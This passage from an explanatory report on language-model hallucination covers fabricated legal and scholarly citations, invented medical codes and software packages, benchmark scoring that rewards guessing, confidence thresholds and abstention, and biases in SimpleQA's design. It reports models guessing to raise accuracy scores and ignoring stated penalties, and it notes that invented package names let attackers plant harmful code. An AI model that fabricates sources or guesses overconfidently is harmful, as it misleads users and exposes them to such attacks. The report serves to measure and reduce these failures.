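But the database can't provide a hallucination rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with a chatbot, including those with no invented citations. Suppose people prepare 100,000 filings with chatbots in one year, 1% of them contain an invented case, and courts notice half of those. The database gains 500 entries. If people prepare 400,000 the next year, only 0.5% contain an invented case, and courts again notice half, the database gains 1,000 entries, twice as many as the year before,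 even though the error rate has halved.

The numerator is incomplete too. An invented case enters the database only if the person filing it fails to check it, an opponent or judge notices, the judge writes about it, and Charlotin hears of the decision. The likelihood of each step can change over time. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the growth, because better detection would also have uncovered many more cases from 2023 and 2024. This argument is weak, since courts have little reason to go back and check citations in cases they have already decided.

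The database also can't show which model invents cases at the highest rate, because a popular chatbot will appear often even if it is unusually accurate, and many entries don't identify the tool. Each entry counts as one case, however many errors it contains. The *Mata* entry, for example, lists ten instances of invented case law, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. Entries also don't record how obscure the legal question was, so the database can't show whether obscure points of law lead to more inventions.

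An audit can give a hallucination rate because it records the total number of answers, but the rate applies only to the questions the researchers chose. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 audit by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for commercial legal research tools. These tools search for documents before answering, so the rates don't measure parametric knowledge. They also don't measure what share of court filings contain invented cases, because lawyers may ask easier or harder questions than the researchers and may check the answers.

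### References on familiar and less familiar topics

The singleton theory does not easily explain why models invent references to scholarly papers, but audits can measure how often they do. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023), an early audit, checked all 636 references in short papers that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote on 42 mostly broad topics, such as Brexit and the purpose of Stonehenge. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%.

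Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, compared topics within a single field. In June 2025, they asked GPT-4o, released in 2024, for literature reviews on three mental disorders. Major depressive disorder is widely known and heavily studied, binge eating disorder less so, and body dysmorphic disorder least of all. For each disorder, the model wrote a general review and a specialized one about digital treatments. The researchers then searched several databases for every reference. When they couldn't find one, they also checked the journal issue in which it had supposedly appeared.

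| Topic | References | Invented | Real, with errors | Fully accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 68 | 4 (6%) | 23 (34%) | 41 (60%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 60 | 17 (28%) | 17 (28%) | 26 (43%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 48 | 14 (29%) | 24 (50%) | 10 (21%) |

GPT-4o invented a much larger share of its references for the two less familiar disorders than for the third. It invented them at about the same rate for both, but it made more mistakes in the real references on body dysmorphic disorder. Across all three topics, 56% of the references were invented or contained an error, less than the "nearly two-thirds" in the paper's conclusion.

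Narrowing the topic had inconsistent effects. For binge eating disorder, the share of invented references rose from 17% in the general review to 46% in the specialized one. For body dysmorphic disorder, it fell from 32% to 24% with the narrower topic, although even less research exists on digital treatments for that disorder.

The model wrote only one review for each combination of disorder and scope, which is one reason for caution. The statistical tests treat the 176 references as independent, but references in the same review are not. If a model starts a review by inventing a research group, for example, it may then credit that group with several papers. The prompt also required at least 20 references per review, which may have encouraged invention on topics where the model knew of only a few papers. About a dozen trials have tested digital treatments for binge eating disorder, compared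 with more than 100 for depression.

The invented references were hard to spot. GPT-4o gave 33 of them a DOI, a permanent identifier that links to a paper online. Of these DOIs, 12 did not work and 21 led to real papers on unrelated subjects, so a reader who checked only that the link opened would miss those 21 invented references.

*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* found similar problems in another narrow field, neurocritical care, which is the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. GPT invented 27% of its references and Grok invented 50%, including clinical trials that never took place. GPT's rate was close to GPT-4o's on the two less familiar disorders, and Grok's was almost twice as high. But there was no matching set of references on a common medical topic, so it's unclear whether the narrowness of the field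 was the cause.

### Medical codes

In one medical study, by contrast, hallucination was almost unrelated to how common a concept was. Hospitals record medical concepts using SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary that gives each concept a numerical code. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) gave three models hospital discharge summaries with the medical phrases already marked and asked for the code for each phrase. The table divides the models' answers into three groups. A code counts as real if it appears in the March 2025 US edition of SNOMED CT.

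| Model | Correct code | Real but wrong code | Non-existent code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 41% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 42% | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 56% | 14% |

Most of the researchers work for Emtelligent, a company that sells a competing coding system, and they used a commercial system to help prepare the reference answers. They acknowledge that this favours their own product. The bias could affect the split between correct and wrong codes, but not the share of codes that don't exist, since anyone can look up whether a code exists.

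Born and colleagues measured how common each concept was by counting its appearances in 100,000 discharge summaries. The correlation between this count and the share of non-existent codes was −0.0386, meaning that models invented slightly more codes for rarer concepts. The relationship is unlikely to be due to chance, but frequency accounts for only about 0.15% of the variation.

The study counted only non-existent codes as hallucinations, which may explain why its result seems to contradict the tests in which models made more errors about less popular subjects. A real code for the wrong disease counted as an ordinary error, and such errors were two to four times as common as hallucinations. In a test of birthdays or film directors, any wrong date or name would count. Models could therefore have chosen the wrong real code much more often for rare concepts without affecting the correlation.

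The frequency measure also differs from the ones used in most tests of factual recall. It counts how often doctors mention a concept in discharge summaries, not how often training text pairs the concept with its code. For example, laboratories report MCV, the average size of a person's red blood cells, in routine blood tests, yet it was one of the phrases for which models most often invented codes. A model could have read about MCV many thousands of times but seldom seen its SNOMED CT code, which appears mainly in technical lists. This fits Kandpal and colleagues' finding that documents about the subject alone did not help models with rare answers. If nearly all the codes are rare in training text, even the most common medical concepts count as rare knowledge for this task.

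The researchers' calculation could also hide a relationship. They used Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line and can understate a relationship when a few concepts are extremely common and most are rare. Half of the concepts also appeared at most twice in the annotated summaries, so the hallucination rate for a single concept was often based on one or two phrases. This adds noise, which tends to weaken a correlation.

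The study has some evidence that rarity matters. SNOMED CT arranges its concepts in a hierarchy from general to specific, and the models invented more codes for the more specific ones. This correlation was also small, averaging 0.09 across the models. Born and colleagues suggest that the general codes appear more often in training text.

Some of the codes counted as invented came from LOINC, a different medical vocabulary, even though the prompt asked GPT-5.2 for SNOMED CT codes. For MCV, the model gave a LOINC code that correctly identifies the test. It had apparently learned something accurate about the concept but did not follow the instruction.

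Non-existent codes are also much easier to catch than wrong birthdays. The last digit of a SNOMED CT code is calculated from the others, so software can detect most made-up codes without looking them up. Of the distinct codes Opus gave for the marked phrases, 34.5% did not exist. Nearly all of those broke the formatting rules, usually because the last digit was wrong. When the models chose from five retrieved codes, they gave almost no non-existent ones, but at most about a fifth of the codes they assigned matched the reference answers.

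### Conversations with sources

Audits that use single questions can miss errors that build up over a conversation. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) has 950 opening questions about law, academic research, medical guidelines and programming. A language model playing the user asks a natural follow-up question after each answer, until the tested model has answered three times. The tested model must cite a source for every factual claim.

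An automated judge checks five claims from each answer outside programming by searching for the sources and reading them, including PDFs. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the citation doesn't match a real source or the source doesn't fully support the claim. In programming, it counts the whole answer as a hallucination if the answer contains any invented package or function. The table shows the results for the two models tested with and without web search.

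| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 34% | 75% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
| The same, with search | 36% | 53% | 49% | 16% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 84% | 86% | 26% | 60% |
| The same, with search | 33% | 30% | 29% | 29% | 30% |

Both models date from late 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones. Search reduced both averages substantially, but it did not help GPT-5.2 with law or Opus with programming. The averages are hard to interpret because they combine the share of false or unsupported claims in three fields with the share of faulty answers in the fourth.

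Fan and colleagues report citation failures separately for the research questions. Subtracting these failures from the total gives the share of claims that cited a source correctly but went beyond what it supported.

| Research questions | Wrong or missing source | Correct source, unsupported claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 28% | 47% | 75% |
| The same, with search | 6% | 46% | 53% |
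| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 45% | 84% |
| The same, with search | 7% | 23% | 30% |

With search, GPT-5.2 made far fewer citation errors, but for almost half of its claims it still cited a real source that did not support them. Fan and colleagues suggest that Opus did better partly because it cited more encyclopaedias, while GPT cited more research papers. Many papers are available only as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results.

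These rates are not comparable with the share of false answers in a short-question test, because a claim counts as a hallucination if the cited paper supports it only partly or not at all, even if the claim is true. The judge is instructed to reject legal citations with any wrong detail, such as the year, so a citation can fail even if its source exists. When two people checked about 120 research claims by hand, the judge's verdicts matched theirs on 97% of the sources but only 88% of the content.

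Hallucination rates rose over the conversation in every field except programming. One reason is that the model's input includes its own earlier answers, along with their mistakes. Between 4% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer on the research questions reappeared in a later one. In programming, the rate fell, probably because conversations started with broad requests and moved on to small fixes, which give the model fewer chances to hallucinate.

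The research questions came from two groups of papers, one with 5 to 30 citations each and the other with more than 1,000. The results still don't compare rare papers with common ones, because the models could cite any source. For example, one question was how survival analysis handles incomplete observations, which many textbooks cover.

In a separate set of short questions, Fan and colleagues asked about real papers with fewer than 50 citations and real works by little-known artists, then asked the same kinds of question about invented papers and artworks. The models hallucinated more about the obscure real items and abstained more often on the invented ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model guesses about an obscure paper because it has seen traces of it, whereas it has seen nothing about an invented one. A test that uses only invented items could therefore make a model look more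 cautious than it is about rare real ones.

The questions about real items were also extremely hard, asking for details such as the DOI of a paper with six citations or the dimensions of a painting shown at a local gallery. A model that could correctly state the paper's findings or name the painter could still fail, so the results don't show how often models get the main facts wrong.

### Software packages and functions

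Programmers build software from packages, which are collections of code that other people have published. A model can invent a package, such as "pandas-pro", or invent a function inside a real one, such as "read_jsonl" in pandas, a widely used Python package for data analysis. Code that calls an invented function usually fails when someone runs it, which reveals the mistake. An invented package can be more dangerous, because an attacker could publish harmful code under that name and wait for people to install it.

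HalluHard includes 50 opening questions for each of four programming languages. Python is by far the most widely used, while Elixir and Scala have much smaller communities. A typical question asks for five Scala packages that perform a particular networking task. The table shows the share of answers with at least one invented package, function or function setting.

| Model, without search | Python | R | Scala | Elixir |
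|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29% | 47% | 63% | 62% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 39% | 41% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 30% | 29% | 34% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20% | 30% | 29% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21% | 21% | 42% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49% | 60% | 80% | 83% |

Most models invented less in Python than in the other languages, which Fan and colleagues see as possible further evidence that rare knowledge leads to more hallucination. They write that every model did best in Python, but GPT-5.2 with thinking did slightly better in R, and Gemini 3 Pro did equally well in both languages. Each figure is based on only 150 answers, so differences of a few points may be due to chance, but the gap between Python and Scala for GPT-5 or DeepSeek is much too large to be explained that way.

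However, a programming language is only a rough measure of rarity. Python has many obscure packages, and every language has some that nearly all its users know. The languages may also differ in how many packages exist for a given task. If only two Scala packages do what a question asks, a request for five encourages the model to invent three. The judge could also add to the gap, because it searches the web to check that packages and functions exist, and may be more likely to miss real ones that few people have written about.

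Thinking reduced GPT-5's rate in Scala from 63% to 41% and in Elixir from 62% to 49%, but raised it in Python from 29% to 35%. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern. Calderon and colleagues argue that thinking helps models recall facts they have stored. If so, it may help more in the less common languages, where more of the answers are hard to recall, but that would not explain why the rates in Python rose.

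Across the models, invented function calls were more common than invented packages. Fan and colleagues suggest that package names appear often online, while details of how a function works may appear only in its documentation or source code. If so, information about a function can be rare even when its package is well known. To test this directly, researchers would have to count how often each function appears in training text and compare the error rates for common and rare functions of the same package.

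## Scoring rules and confidence thresholds

Most tests of language models report accuracy, which scores a wrong answer the same as an abstention. A model that hasn't learned a shopkeeper's birthday therefore loses nothing by guessing a date, and it might gain a point. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice when a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other response. This holds whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, because at least one of them has some chance of being correct.

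### How accuracy rewards guessing

In a post on OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's small models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The older model, o4-mini, has higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. For every 100 questions, it attempted 51 more, getting 2 more right and 49 more wrong. If the scoring rule deducted a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score higher.

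When Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison for their *Nature* article, they also tried telling both models never to abstain. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 16% to 22%, overtaking o4-mini's, which stayed at about 20%. But GPT-5-mini's overall error rate rose from 21% to 77%, and only about 9% of its additional answers were correct. o4-mini's original lead in accuracy apparently came from guessing more often.

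### How popular benchmarks treat abstention

To find out how common this kind of scoring is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, taken from four well-known leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including multiple-choice science tests, mathematics problems and SWE-bench, which gives credit for a programming task only if the model's code passes a set of checks.

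The exception was WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a reply that does not meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore get a lower rating than a reply with an invented fact.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, also reports how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that this does not measure hallucination. A model that answered every question wrongly, and stated 0% confidence each time, would have a perfect calibration score.

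The survey covers only the tests that get the most attention. Five of its ten tests came from HELM Capabilities, a leaderboard whose parent project has hundreds of other tests, some of which accept "I don't know" as the correct answer. Most of the ten test reasoning or programming more than rare facts. Leaderboards may be starting to change, since the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index now gives some credit for abstaining instead of answering wrongly. Kalai and colleagues argue that new hallucination tests will have little influence while the main benchmarks reward guessing, so they want to change how those benchmarks score answers.

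### The threshold rule

The usual remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being correct can expect

p − L × (1 − p)

points from giving it. This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L), which is the correctness threshold, t. The table applies the rule to a model that is 60% sure of its answer.

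| Penalty (L) | Threshold (t) | Expected score for answering when 60% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

A model whose confidence is between 50% and 75% should answer when the penalty for a wrong answer, L, is 1 and abstain when L is 3. AA-Omniscience's net score uses a penalty of 1, so answering raises the expected score whenever the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues lists the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.

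A tester can create the same incentive by giving partial credit for abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0, a model with 60% confidence has an expected score of 0.6 if it answers and 0.75 if it abstains. The scores are on a different scale, but the confidence threshold is still 75%.

The same threshold determines whether a model's total score on a test is positive. With a penalty of 3, a model needs more than three correct answers for each wrong one, so more than 75% of its attempts must be correct. A model with a negative score would have done better by abstaining from every question.

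Confidence thresholds are much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that can reject a case instead of classifying it. The system should reject a case when the probability of the most likely label falls below a threshold, which depends on how bad an error is relative to a rejection. Designers often pass the rejected cases to a person. Exam boards have also penalized wrong answers, for example in India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, and they tell students about the penalty in advance.

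Chow's rule assumes accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* shows that the rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. This is a serious limitation for language models, which are often overconfident.

### Open and closed rubrics

An open-rubric question includes the rule for scoring errors and abstentions, which a closed-rubric question omits. To see how this difference affects the case for reducing hallucinations, Kalai and colleagues put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models of 2025. They used a simple method to reduce hallucinations, in which each model answered a question twice, gave its first answer if it judged the two consistent, and otherwise abstained.

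The table shows the results under a closed rubric. Kalai and colleagues published the accuracies and the scores at a penalty of 1. Subtracting each score from the corresponding accuracy gives the overall error rate.

| Model | Correct | Correct, with check | Wrong | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
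| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Opus. It also reduced accuracy by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who judged it by accuracy alone would reject it.

The next table shows the scores at a penalty of 1. For the open rubric, Kalai and colleagues added the scoring rule to each question and expressed it as partial credit for abstaining.

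| Model | Closed | Closed, with check | Open | Open, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule improved every model's score, even without the check. It helped Grok 4 about as much as the check did, but it helped Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 less. The check raised scores under both rubrics, so when errors are penalized, developers have a reason to adopt it whether or not the question states the rule.

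The open rubric makes more difference when wrong answers carry no penalty. The question then includes an instruction never to abstain, and accuracy was 1 to 2 points higher with the mitigation than without it, instead of 3 to 13 points lower. However, Kalai and colleagues changed the mitigation for this case. Since abstaining would be pointless, they had the model choose the better of its two answers. The result shows that a developer can adapt the use of a second answer to the scoring rule, but not that the consistency check itself improves accuracy.

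With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the questions stated the rule. Fewer than 75% of their answers were correct with a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% with a penalty of 9. The models abstained more at higher thresholds, with one exception, but not enough to avoid negative scores.

The experiment used each provider's default settings and didn't adjust for cost, so its results are not a fair ranking of the four models. The check also takes a lot of compute, because it needs two answers and a comparison for every question.

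### Whether models follow a stated threshold

Other researchers have found that models respond much less to stated penalties. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 leading models questions on school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, with penalties for wrong answers ranging from 1 to 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong.

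Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found a similar lack of response. They then applied the threshold themselves, asking each model for its confidence and replacing its answer with an abstention when the confidence was too low. On Humanity's Last Exam, this improved all ten models' average scores at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-nano's score, scaled to allow for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.69 to just below zero. But all ten scores remained negative, so abstaining from every question would still have been better. The models' stated confidence was too high for the threshold to work properly. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, had an average confidence of 89%, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 50 points on average.

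These tests depend heavily on reasoning, which may partly explain why the results differ from those on SimpleQA. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) used short factual questions, half of them from PopQA. Its main experiment covered four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of post-training, and used the wording from the *Nature* article.

At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", this rose to 91%. The threshold itself had almost no effect. Raising it from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 points with the extra line and by 5.5 points without it. A model that followed the rule and kept its beliefs fixed would never abstain less at a higher threshold.

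Moon also gave the models the probability that an answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.04. Some larger models did better on this task, but their decisions about their own answers still changed little with the threshold. The study did not include the most capable models, so it doesn't contradict the *Nature* result, but it shows that a high abstention rate under an open rubric can come from the wording alone. To check that a model is following the rule, a tester has to vary the threshold and see whether abstentions rise with it.

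### Why thresholds matter most in the tail

A penalty for wrong answers has little effect on how a model should handle questions it is nearly certain about. Many answers about rare facts are guesses, and the confidence threshold determines how many of those guesses the model should give. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 100 questions about well-known films (the head) and 100 about obscure ones (the tail), with these confidence levels.

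| Confidence | Head questions | Tail questions |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80 | 20 |
| 80% | 10 | 20 |
| 60% | 10 | 20 |
| 10% | 0 | 40 |

If the model follows the threshold rule exactly, it can expect these results.

| Threshold | Head: correct | Head: wrong | Head: abstained | Tail: correct | Tail: wrong | Tail: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 10 | 0 | 51 | 49 | 0 |
| 50% | 90 | 10 | 0 | 47 | 13 | 40 |
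| 75% | 84 | 6 | 10 | 35 | 5 | 60 |
| 90% | 76 | 4 | 20 | 19 | 1 | 80 |

Raising the threshold from 0% to 50% prevents 36 wrong answers in the tail and loses only 4 correct ones, but changes nothing in the head. A much smaller change can also matter if many answers have similar confidence. Moving the threshold from 59% to 61% turns 20 tail answers into abstentions, twice as many as in the head.

The threshold also affects the apparent difference between common and rare facts. With no penalty, the model makes almost five times as many errors in the tail as in the head. At a threshold of 75%, it makes slightly fewer errors in the tail than in the head, although it still knows just as little about obscure films. GPT-4's results in Head-to-Tail had the same pattern.

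A real model's confidence is probably least reliable for the same rare facts. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, then used questions with known answers to convert its response into a probability. When Moon fitted this conversion on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA with a 75% threshold, the models answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than if they had always abstained, so fewer than three-quarters of those answers were correct. When Moon fitted it on PopQA and applied it to TriviaQA, the probabilities were too low.

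This suggests that a threshold set using better-known facts lets through too many errors about obscure ones. The evidence is indirect, because the two collections differ in more than rarity and Moon doesn't report this result by popularity. A tester can avoid the problem by checking the model's confidence separately on questions about obscure facts, but needs enough of these questions with reliable answers.

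### Objections to stated penalties

People who use chatbots almost never say how serious a wrong answer would be, so a model could follow stated thresholds perfectly in a test and still guess when someone asks an ordinary question. Kalai and colleagues accept that closed rubrics are closer to real use and could test whether a model can judge the seriousness of an error for itself. For example, inventing the meaning of an acronym is less dangerous than overstating how many people a lift can hold. But testers would then have to agree on how serious each kind of error is. An open rubric avoids this by giving the model a penalty and testing whether it can adjust to it, which is useful but narrower.

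Any single penalty for wrong answers is also arbitrary, and it can determine which model ranks first. On the current version of AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.1 gets more questions right than Gemini 4 Carbon but gets many more wrong. Fable scores higher if the penalty is less than about half a point, and Carbon scores higher if it is more.

Training can produce the same trade-off. Mohamadi and colleagues trained copies of one small model on logic puzzles, using a different error penalty for each copy. The copy trained without a penalty scored 0.84 when errors weren't penalized but −2.36 when the penalty was 20 points. The copy trained with a penalty of 10 scored 0.56 under the 20-point penalty, but one trained with a penalty of 20 learned to abstain from every puzzle. No copy was best at every penalty. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues argue that stating the confidence threshold could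 remove this trade-off, because one model could then adapt to every penalty. Current models don't do this reliably.

Hedged answers are harder to score because they don't fit neatly into the categories of correct, wrong and abstaining. "Sometime in autumn" is a true answer to the question about Adam Kalai's birthday, but a grader might mark it as correct, too vague or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues still prefer these three categories to grading answers only as right or wrong.

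How a grader treats hedges can change the results considerably. In Moon's experiments without the "I abstain" line, a language model grader classified about 20% of replies as abstentions. In more than a third of these, the first sentence contained no statement that the model was abstaining. This was true of nearly all abstentions for three of the four model families, so requiring such a statement would have reduced their abstention rates almost to zero. The grader's treatment of hedges matters more when the penalty for wrong answers is higher. With a penalty of 9, reclassifying one reply in a hundred from an abstention to a wrong answer lowers the average score by 0.09 points.

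### Error-coverage curves

A tester can report the error rate at many confidence thresholds instead of choosing one penalty for wrong answers. An error-coverage curve, often called a risk-coverage curve, plots the error rate on attempted questions against coverage, the share of questions that the model answers.

To draw a risk-coverage curve, the tester collects an answer and a confidence score for every question and ranks the answers by confidence. The first point includes only the most confident answers. The tester then lowers the threshold step by step, recalculating the error rate as less confident answers are added, until all answers are included (100% coverage). If confidence is informative, the error rate starts low and rises along the curve. If the model is as confident in its wrong answers as in its correct ones, the curve is roughly flat, and no threshold will separate them.

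The invented film results give four points for each group.

| Threshold | Head: coverage | Head: attempted error rate | Tail: coverage | Tail: attempted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| 75% | 90% | 6.7% | 40% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 100% | 10% | 60% | 21.7% |
| 0% | 100% | 10% | 100% | 49% |

Someone who can accept one error in twenty answers could use the model for 80% of the questions about well-known films but only 20% of those about obscure ones. This comparison is more useful than comparing error rates at a single threshold, because it shows how much less often someone can use the model for rare facts at the same level of reliability.

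Readers can also use the curve to calculate a score for any penalty they choose. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* gives an equivalent formula on a different scale, which becomes

score = coverage × (1 − attempted error rate − t) / (1 − t)

as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) implies. For the tail at a threshold of 75%, this is 0.4 × (1 − 0.125 − 0.75) / 0.25, or 0.2. Counting points gives the same result, since 35 correct answers minus 3 × 5 for the wrong ones leaves 20 points per hundred questions.

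Moon tested small models on a mixture of TriviaQA and PopQA questions. When the models had to answer everything, they got between 39% and 65% wrong. With external confidence thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, average coverage was 46%, 17% and 4%, and error rates were 29%, 18% and 11%. These threshold results are somewhat optimistic because Moon calibrated the confidence scores using answers from the same set of questions.

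Researchers often reduce the curve to one number. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses the area under the curve, where lower is better, and also the error rates at 80% and 90% coverage. The same improvement can look much larger or smaller depending on the measure. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), having Qwen-7B check its own answers on a science test reduced the error rate at 80% coverage from 37% to 27%. At a fixed error rate of 10%, self-checking raised coverage from about 1% to 46%. The area can also hide the fact that one model is better at low coverage and another at high coverage.

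A model that abstains without an external threshold gives only one pair of coverage and error rate per prompt, rather than a curve. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) recommends comparing such a model with a threshold method at the same coverage. Matching coverage would also make the SimpleQA comparison fairer. Under the original prompt, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 48% of questions and got 54% of those wrong, while o4-mini answered 99% and got 76% wrong. The lower error rate could come from better knowledge or just from skipping harder questions. When both models were instructed to guess in a rerun, they answered almost everything, and their error rates on attempted questions differed little, at 78% and 80%.

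For rare knowledge, a tester should publish separate curves for the head, torso and tail, and mark the points where the model abstains under stated thresholds, such as 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. If a marked point lies above the curve, the model's own decisions are worse than a simple cut-off on its confidence would be. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) advises against interpreting error rates based on fewer than 50 accepted answers, so a test at 20% coverage needs at least 250 tail questions.

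## Test design and the reported rate

A test is only useful for comparing strong models if they get some questions wrong. By 2024, strong models did well on older tests such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions, so OpenAI built SimpleQA from questions that its existing models had trouble with. Choosing hard questions made the test more informative, but it also pushed error rates well above what people would see in ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues later used SimpleQA in their comparisons.

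### Questions that earlier models got wrong

Human annotators wrote the 4,326 questions for *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). A typical question is which US television station first showed the Canadian series *To Serve and Protect* (the answer is KVOS-TV). For each question, the annotator found a web page with the answer, graded the replies of four OpenAI models, and kept the question only if at least one reply was wrong. All four models were versions of GPT-4 until near the end of the work, when OpenAI replaced one with the weaker GPT-3.5, which let some easier questions through.

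Suppose a tester writes 1,000 questions, an older model gets 100 of them wrong, and the tester publishes only those 100 as the test. A newer model gets 60 of the 100 wrong, along with 10 of the 900 discarded questions. Its error rate is 60% on the published test but 7% on the original 1,000 questions, compared with 10% for the older model. A reader who saw only the published rate would think the newer model got most of the tester's questions wrong.

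GPT-4o answered 61% of SimpleQA questions incorrectly in 2024. Wei and colleagues also checked that the questions were hard for other companies' models as well as OpenAI's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not used to select the questions, answered 29% correctly and 36% incorrectly and abstained on the rest.

The filter also tends to keep faulty questions. If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the question passes the filter. Suppose 1% of draft questions have a wrong key, and the filter keeps all of these but only a tenth of the others. About 9% of the surviving questions would have a wrong key. OpenAI had a second annotator answer every question independently, and removed those where the two disagreed. After a third annotator answered 1,000 of the remaining questions, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% were still faulty. One common fault was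 not specifying whether a distance between two cities was by road or by air.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) report further problems. They found that 119 of the questions asked when Colombian municipalities were founded, and that almost a third of all questions asked for a date. They removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics and types of answer, and corrected or dropped questions whose sources disagreed. They also dropped 809 questions because the websites with the answers restrict how AI developers use their content. The table shows how the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's best model, changed as they made these revisions. The score averages accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones, but Gemini attempted nearly all of them, so its score is close to its accuracy on all questions.

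| Stage | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| Duplicates and restricted sites removed, topics balanced | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Conflicting sources resolved or removed | 1,073 | 56.5% |
| Numerical answers given an acceptable range | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Easy questions removed | 1,000 | 55.6% |

Fixing the questions and the numerical answers raised the score by 4.4 points. Haas and colleagues then removed 73 questions that leading models had all answered correctly, to leave future models more room to improve, and the score fell by 2.8 points. The score would fall by about that much if Gemini 2.5 Pro had also answered nearly all 73 correctly. The final score is close to the original only because the fall offset most of the rise.

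Selecting questions this way can also affect the ranking. When choosing among similar questions, Haas and colleagues preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. Three models (GPT-4o and the newer Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4) scored significantly lower on the new version than on the original, by 3.5 to 4.4 points. A model used to select hard questions is at a disadvantage because questions it missed by bad luck are more likely to stay in the test, and closely related models may share some of its gaps. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly higher on the new version, so using a related model for selection doesn't always lower a model's score.

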